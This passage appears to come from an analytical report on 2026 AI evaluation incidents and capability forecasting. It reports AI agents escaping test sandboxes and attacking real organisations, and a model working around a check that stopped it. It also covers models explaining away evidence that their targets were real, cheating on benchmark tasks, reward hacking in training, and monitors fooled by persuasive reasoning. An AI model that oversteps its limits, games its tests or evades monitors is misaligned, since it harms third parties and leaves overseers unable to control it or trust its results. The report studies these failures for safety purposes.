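| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face |

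The first sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert two weeks before it. This is the strongest evidence for the argument that organisational neglect was to blame, because monitoring produced warnings that the company did not act on adequately. OpenAI admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Under its new rules, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

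### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a simpler failure. Since February 2025, Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills before releasing them, partly in environments built by outside companies. In the evaluations that went wrong, the model was, according to its instructions, in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, and their instructions set no limits on where they could look for the answer.

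Three models attacked real organisations. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws.

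Anthropic had not noticed any of the incidents when they happened. It began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and within a day found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected in a letter that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

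In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it had told the models something false about their surroundings. It has since partly changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' tendency to explain away evidence and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written.

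Experiments on the Mythos 5 incident led to this revision. The researchers restarted the model at various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The false instruction may have started the problem but doesn't fully explain why the model continued.

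Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the evaluations had been offline as intended. In the spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it had strengthened the sandboxes for its own training and testing. Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

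### How much the retrospective tests prove

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the agents' abilities were manageable, and OpenAI's mistake was to run them without those safeguards.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the production classifiers would have flagged the models' work on the evaluation as unsafe, and the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that the company tested. OpenAI also reports that the version of its written-reasoning monitor in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In the company's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and scaffold of its coding product could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task more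 than 100-fold.

OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so that last result does not show what the July version would have done. A hundredfold reduction could also leave some risk in an evaluation of this size. If half of all runs originally led to an attack, one in 200 still would, which is four or five runs across 898 tasks, and one may be enough when agents can share what they find.

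A more serious limitation is that some of these tests used recordings. A reviewer that flags an action in an old record can recognise the action, but the agent had no chance to respond. When a check stopped OpenAI's long-running model, the model found a way round it. A warning also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and the staff who let the evaluation continue after the June alert might have done the same after a better alert.

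Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards gave mixed results. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind its incidents, and the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. But a monitor that reviews written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Even when installed correctly, such a monitor can fail against a model that argues well.

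Production classifiers that blocked the hacking tasks would have spoiled the measurement, so the precautions that AI as Normal Technology and the security practitioners have in mind must work from outside, through isolation, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run. It would also help to confirm beforehand that every task has a solution, which Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

### Evidence that the models had changed

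OpenAI says that when earlier models met the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. In the GitHub case, earlier models gave up on publishing their results, while the new one persisted until it found a weakness. If the tasks and sandboxes were the same, the difference must come from the model. The weakness was presumably there all along, and OpenAI had no reason to notice it while its models gave up early.

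In the Hugging Face incident, agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. That is hard to explain by missing basic precautions alone, since a company cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about, though it can assume such flaws exist and add further barriers. OpenAI presents the incident as a critical shift in what attackers can do. It has an interest in that interpretation, because a new kind of threat is less embarrassing than an ignored alert. Its critics are judging in hindsight, which can make any missed precaution look basic.

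A model's behaviour may also have changed, rather than its skill. OpenAI built a test from the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks and included surrounding systems that a model could attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests run without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, never did. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Greater ability doesn't always bring more of this behaviour. However, both comparisons were simulated, and Anthropic's newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might act differently on real systems.

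Poor controls during training can produce such behaviour. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training for getting answers in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during a training run for the research model behind the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 tasks in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and none of the ordinary models behaved as badly. In April, Anthropic had found faults in over 10% of the tasks it was using for training, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about them. The two explanations overlap here, because a neglected check in training can change the model that later controls have to contain. However, Anthropic did not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause.

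### What would separate the two explanations

Researchers could separate the effects of the model from those of the controls by varying each independently in preserved copies of the original environments that cannot reach real systems.

| Experiment | Expected result if weak controls were the main cause | Expected result if the model's ability or persistence was the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
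| An older model in the original setup, with the same time and token budget | It gets out too | It fails or gives up |
| The original model with ordinary safeguards, free to respond when they block it | It stays inside | It sometimes gets out |

Equal budgets matter because an older model that stops early may just have run out of tokens. The researchers would also have to remove anything that earlier agents had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it reproduced an attack that had already succeeded, so that doesn't show it could have found the attack on its own. Somebody other than the developer should run the experiments, since the developer has an interest in the result.

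Existing evidence fills in parts of this table. Anthropic's incidents involved an open connection, basic techniques and models going back to an early version of Opus 4.6, so weak controls are the better explanation, although the models' recklessness made the harm worse. Comparison with earlier models suggests that the long-running model was more persistent, but OpenAI has not published how many attempts the earlier models made or what budgets they had. Both the agents' skill and weak controls contributed to the Hugging Face case, since the agents needed considerable skill to get out and OpenAI had several opportunities to stop them.

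### Why internal use is the weak point

Some critics are reassured that these incidents happened inside the companies. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, observe that every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compare the tests to trial flights of new aircraft. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, uses the same comparison to make the opposite point, describing an aircraft that falls on people who were not even passengers. The long-running model also fits the critics' argument less well, because some of its misbehaviour occurred while it was doing ordinary work for OpenAI's staff.

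A company's strongest models stay inside the company for weeks or months before release, and some are never released. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Developers also understand these internal models least, because they are still testing them.

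They often run with fewer safeguards too, and not only in tests, because researchers need access that customers don't get. Transformer points out that a malicious employee, or an outsider who broke in, could misuse such a model. It also warns that models now write much of the code for developing their successors. A model that secretly spoiled experiments could do damage that would be hard to tell from ordinary research error.

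Outsiders see little of this. When Transformer examined three American state laws on frontier AI in July, only California's SB 53 was in force. It requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but the reports are confidential, and a single adviser in a state office reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices the reports describe. New York's law has nearly the same wording on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. One commentator quoted in the article believes the Hugging Face incident would not have been reportable under any of the three laws.

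By late November, this had become a dispute about whether to release the strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some believed that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future models for internal use and offer the public only products built on them.

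If models are escaping the stronger sandboxes and monitors that both companies introduced after July, neglect is now a much weaker explanation. The article does not say which controls were in place during these tests, so it cannot establish whether neglect was to blame, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous employees' accounts. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training.

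Keeping the models inside would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but staff would still be using them inside, where the worst incidents of the year began. Even fewer outsiders could examine them. Business Standard reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework that would include independent oversight of advanced models.

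## Whether recent gains broke with the trend and could have been forecast

If new abilities appear at unpredictable thresholds, AI performance should occasionally jump in ways that forecasters miss. New results should instead stay close to the trend on a good measure if progress is smooth and only looks sudden because of coarse scoring. Three data series go back far enough to check this: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and the cyber time horizon of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

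A series can leave its trend in two ways. In a jump in level, one model lands well above the line, and progress then continues from there at the old rate. In a change of slope, the line gets steeper without any single model standing out. A jump shortens developers' preparation time once, while a steeper slope shortens it before every later model. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two or three models after a break usually fit either description.

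### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No benchmark stays useful for long. Early models score near zero, later ones near 100%, and only those in between are easy to compare. Epoch AI gets round this by fitting one curve to many benchmarks at once. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is about

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

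The formula also shows how steady progress can look sudden on a benchmark. With α = 0.3, a score goes from 10% to 90% while ability rises by about 15 points, which currently takes about a year.

In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record among reasoning models has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Among models without extended reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. The new line also seems to start a step above the older one. On the day o1-preview came out, the older line stood at about 132.6 and the new one at 137.3, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

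The date of the break is less certain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model, so reasoning models may not be the whole cause. The slope of 6 points may also be too low, because Epoch AI starts that line with an unusually good model, which makes the line look shallower. That model is GPT-4, and no other company's model beat its score for almost a year.

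### How far ahead of its time o1-preview was

The best candidate for a jump on this index is o1-preview. In the 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, the record rose from 130.0 to 135.8 (135.9 in an earlier edition of the index). AI Impacts' formula for historical discontinuities turns this into years of progress. If the earlier rate was 8 points a year, the result is

(135.8 − 130.0)/8 − 84/365 ≈ 0.5 years.

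So o1-preview arrived about six months early. The answer depends heavily on the earlier rate, and Epoch AI's data support several.

| Points a year | Source of the rate | o1-preview's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The record from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 months |
| 6 | The line for models without extended reasoning | 9 months |
| 8 | The best score before April 2024 | 6 months |
| 15 | The best score after April 2024 | 2 months |

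The two-month figure is right only if progress had already sped up in April 2024. Nobody could have known this in September, since most of the evidence for the faster rate came later. The score itself is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and at 8 points a year that means a lead of anything from under a month to eleven months. (o1-mini, released the same day, scores slightly higher, at 136.6.)

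On any of these assumptions, the jump is small by historical standards. AI Impacts counted only jumps at least ten years ahead of the trend, and the largest were more than a hundred years ahead. If the trend is 8 points a year, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 212 to be ten years ahead. The best model in Epoch AI's September data scored about 50 points less than that.

Each of the twelve records that followed was at most about two months ahead of a trend of 14 points a year. The full version of o1, released three months after the preview, had the largest lead. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 when the trend line was at 160.1, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 162.0. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 167, less than two points above the line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next major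 model on 9 November. Epoch AI's line for that week is at 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so a new record would have to be above that interval to count as a clear break.

A straight line on this index is weak evidence about any one ability or about ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

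The line also shows only what companies have released. According to Globaia, METR's November assessment of Anthropic put the company's progress on its own version of the index above Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR counted newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind that release, which was better at AI research than the version customers got. A jump in capability could therefore happen inside a company months before it appears on a public chart.

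### METR's time horizon

METR measures models against the time that people need. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Neither measures how long the model itself works, since it may do a two-hour task in ten minutes.

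The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and nearly two hours for o3 soon afterwards. Over those years it doubled roughly every seven months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to five months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, fitted METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's January 2026 table implied a doubling time of 89 days for the 50% horizon since 2024, although METR later corrected its method and lowered recent values by up to a fifth.

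All these estimates show a change in slope. The size of the change depends on the starting date, the success rate and the version of the data, but even the slower estimates matter. A horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and sevenfold if it doubles every 4.2 months.

The evidence for a jump in level is much weaker. Adding Claude Mythos Preview to AISI's fit only shortens the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. But METR began to run out of tasks with Mythos Preview. It put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in a test, the result cannot show whether its abilities extend slightly or vastly beyond those tasks.

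GPT-5.6 Sol posed a worse problem because it cheated in some attempts, getting a passing result without doing the task as intended. METR estimates its horizon at 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The second figure is about 24 times the first, or about four and a half doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, the choice of how to score these attempts changes the estimate by more than a year and a half of progress.

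The curve is so sensitive because a handful of long tasks determine its upper end. If a model cheats mostly on those and METR accepts the results, hardly any failures remain to show where its ability runs out, and the estimate can go far beyond the longest task in the set. Neither the estimate that accepts these results nor the one that rejects them is clearly right, because a successful cheat doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol's results can therefore support either answer to whether 2026 broke with METR's trend, depending on which estimate is used.

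### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI applies the same idea to computer security. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models released at different times. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

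In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI counts these gains among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

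If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line when it came out in September 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 months would raise the horizon from 16 minutes to about 40 by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Even if its real horizon was only four hours, it would have been about a year ahead of the line, a larger lead than o1-preview's on most of the assumptions above. This estimate is rough, and the lead would be smaller if Sonnet 4.5 was below the line.

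Pass marks probably don't explain this gain, because a time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. A sixfold increase in the horizon means the error rate per step fell to about a sixth of what it was.

The small number of long tasks is a better reason for doubt. Suppose a model can reliably do 80% of all the eight-hour tasks that AISI might have chosen. There is still a 26% chance that it can reliably do all six in the suite. Without failures on the longest tasks, nothing in the data limits how high the estimated horizon can go, and AISI's error bars for both models extend far upwards. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

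AISI's two cyber ranges, simulated company networks without active defenders, provide a separate check. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range, which requires a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed the other range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An earlier version with the same name had done worse in AISI's tests. AISI concludes that a notable jump doesn't always need a new release, so a chart with one point per model can miss part of the change.

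The cyber horizon changed slope and then appears to have jumped. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Their results are not enough to tell, because both models came out in the same month and came close to the limit of what the test can measure.

On Epoch AI's general index, the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the trend line, and the Pro version scored slightly above it. A developer watching only that index in April 2026 would have seen an ordinary release, while AISI was recording one of its largest jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano could each cite this result as support for his view.

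### Forecasts from trend lines

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a straight line, and it has recently worked well on the Epoch index. The estimate of 15 points a year comes from data up to December 2025, when the record was 155.1. Extending that trend by six months gives 162.5 for 9 June 2026, exactly what Claude Fable 5 scored that day. Extending it by nearly nine months gives 166.0 for the day GPT-6 Astra arrived, and that model scored 167.

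This accuracy is partly luck. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between Epoch's two analyses, a difference of more than three weeks of progress. The interval for mid-November is almost ten points wide, or about eight months of progress.

The method also fails when the trend changes. Someone who extended the older rate of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted a score of about 146 for June 2026. The actual score was almost 17 points higher, a gap of more than a year of progress even at the new rate. A trend line works as long as whatever drives the trend stays the same, but it can't be used to predict when that will change. METR looked for such changes in its assessment of Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months,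 and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. But METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Extrapolating a single ability is harder. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, used data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested Astra on the same tasks, about five months after the data ended. Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and AISI estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks. The plausible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra came close to the limit of what this test can measure too, but even the low end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

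The largest gains were on tasks that require several consecutive steps, such as following a chain of references. A developer relying on the published forecast would have expected monitoring of written reasoning to remain useful for longer.

Epoch AI also used a model's score on the general index to predict its METR time horizon. According to Aigazine, the fit explained 92% of the variation in METR's results and predicted about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's January table listed that model at 5 hours 20 minutes, which would still be over four hours if METR's later correction reduced it by a fifth. The prediction was therefore too low by close to one doubling, or several months of progress. An error of this size can occur even with a close fit to past results, because the horizons in the data range from seconds to hours.

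A developer or government can also forecast open models' abilities fairly well from what closed models could do half a year earlier. In 2026 tests, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best openly available model for cyber tasks, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. This method can't be used to forecast the leading model's abilities. AISI's comparison also used closed models from before the April jump, so the wait for an open equivalent of Mythos Preview may be longer.

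### Forecasts from fine-tuning and computing power

Researchers can extrapolate a trend only for an ability that models already show. In 2024, Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues proposed a way to forecast abilities that have not yet appeared, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They observed that fine-tuning models on a task makes the jump in performance appear in smaller models than it would with prompting alone, and that more fine-tuning data lowers the threshold further. By fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data and recording the model size at which the jump occurred, they could extrapolate to no fine-tuning and estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability with prompting alone.

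"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tests a way to forecast how much training computation language models need before they score above chance on a task. The tests used four standard language benchmarks where this threshold was already known. In some cases, the method predicted the threshold using only models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. If the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, a factor of four gives around ten months of warning, which is enough time to build a safeguard.

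The method needs a test for the ability and examples to train on, so a developer who used it for a dangerous skill would have to teach that skill to a small model. The 2024 experiments also used pretrained models and fairly simple tasks, whereas many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, tools and larger token budgets. The basic idea still seems sound. If a weaker model learns a task from a few hundred examples, that is a reason to expect the next model to do it without any.

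Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how high a model's score could go after good post-training, given the computation spent on its pretraining. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and over 2,000 that they tested themselves, all with openly available weights. Such models vary greatly even at the same size, because people have fine-tuned them in many different ways. Instead of the average, the researchers therefore estimate a boundary that 98% of models should fall below:

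q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz), where z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining computation.

The curve starts at a floor of y₀, rises as computation increases and levels off at y₀ + L. The fitting procedure penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on difficult science questions.

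To test whether the boundary holds over time, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because its boundary kept rising as training methods improved.

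The forecast's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a simple baseline that ignored computation, but even two points is a large error when the target is 98%. It could mean that twice as many models as intended are above the boundary, and those models matter most to anyone worried about surprises. Zhang and colleagues also tested the boundary only at amounts of computation that the earlier period had already covered. They were forecasting what better post-training would do for models of familiar sizes, not how a model larger than any before it would perform. They point out that a new kind of training method could raise the boundary, and that the sign would be too many new models above the old one, so the change would be detected only after those models existed.

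The boundary may be more useful for finding latent abilities than for determining when new ones appeared. If a developer's model scores 30% where models of its size can reach 54%, better post-training could probably raise its score substantially. Base models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Their scores were also erratic, and larger models quite often did worse than smaller ones. After post-training, the best scores rose much more steadily with computation. A base model's weak result is therefore poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

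### How the experts did

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts for numerical predictions that it can later check. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests, the median expert predicted a best score of 14%, but models reached 33%.

The forecast was badly wrong, but the underlying progress was less surprising than the scores were. If a solution fails whenever one step fails, raising the score from 14% to 33% requires cutting errors per step by only 44%. The experts may have been roughly right about how quickly models were becoming more reliable but misjudged how much this would raise an all-or-nothing score.

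In a second question, the experts forecast the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and METR had already reported 3 hours 6 minutes in May. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would grow by the remaining 18 minutes in less than three weeks. If the trend continued for the rest of the year, the horizon would reach ten or eleven hours, about three times the median forecast. An all-or-nothing score cannot explain why the forecast was so far below the trend, because the horizon had been growing exponentially for years and METR had published the data. The experts seem to have expected the growth to slow down.

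Both median forecasts erred in the same direction, as did Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad. So did *Think Fast*, which used a statistical trend rather than intuition. Two questions are a small sample, however, and some experts were closer than the median. The simple line through the Epoch index was more accurate than all of these forecasts, but on an easier question.

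Forecasts that are too low do harm when people use them to design tests. A laboratory that expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year would have had little reason to pay experts for tasks that take several days. AISI's longest narrow task takes 12 hours, which was already too short by spring.

### What would settle the question

Much of this evidence, such as OpenAI's loss thresholds, comes from people who looked at a chart after the models were released. Forecasts that developers register before training a model would be far better evidence.

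Each forecast would have to name an ability and specify the tasks that count as showing it, the setup, the token budget and a rule for handling cheating. It would also give a probability and the point in training to which it applies, such as a date, an amount of computation or a loss value. An outside body would hold the forecasts until training ended.

Suppose a developer lists 20 abilities that its current model lacks, and six of them usually appear in each new generation. A forecaster who gives each ability a 30% chance will have an average Brier score (the squared error of a probability, so lower is better) of 0.21 if six appear. A forecaster who knows which six will appear, and gives them 80% and the others 10%, will score 0.02. If abilities appear at thresholds nobody can predict, no method should do much better than 0.21 over several generations. Forecasters should score well below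 that if finer measurements, fine-tuned small models or better setups reveal abilities early and they use them. Retesting the old model in the new setup would show how many of the six had been latent.

A separate team could search the finished model for significant abilities that were not on the list, to allow for ones nobody had imagined. If the team kept finding such abilities, that would be the kind of evidence the threshold view now mostly lacks.

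It is still unclear how the cyber horizon changed after April 2026. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. If it runs both older and newer models on them, it will be able to plot a trend that isn't capped by the tests' maximum score. If the gain was a one-off jump, later models' horizons will be higher than the old trend predicted but will still double about every 4.7 months. If a new trend began, they will double faster than that.

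Developers would also have to say in advance which result would make them act. In one exercise, teams of biologists used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a research problem, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what number would have changed the decision, and he doubts that the method will catch a real step change before it arrives.

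## How far tests understate what a model can do

A model may score below a developer's limit only because the tester stopped it too soon. For years this hardly mattered, because models lost track of long tasks and couldn't recover from their mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly made their failed attempts longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

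AISI ran the experiments with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Recent models gained more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

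The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and reaching 55% would take a budget of 1.25 billion. Further gains soon become expensive, but attempts in AISI's tests cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,550, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a model.

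AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, where one test stopped at 5 million. AISI does not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but its researchers' technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, suggests they are relative. There, the same tenfold increase raised the average mathematics score from 50.8% to 62.5%, a gain of 11.7 points, or 23% in relative terms. On the academic questions, even going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added only 9.3 points, also well short of 22. If the software figure is relative too, those scores rose from roughly 53% to 66%.

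### Why long tasks suffer most

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 60% to 100% more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the exponent implies, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so both are best treated as rough, but longer tasks clearly need more tokens. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

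The token budget affects the time horizons in the previous section, which were measured with 2.5 million tokens per task. With that budget, AISI now puts the leading models' 80% cyber horizon at roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it is about 14 hours. The difference equals 13 months of progress at AISI's February 2026 rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

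The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. Fixing the budget made the comparison between models fair but hid part of the improvement, because newer models are better at using a large budget.

### How much more newer models gain

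*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tests this last point most carefully. The researchers used one simple scaffold to run three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the feedback showed whether each answer was right. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. The table compares the budgets that other testers typically use with the larger ones in this experiment.

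| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer terminal | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
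| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

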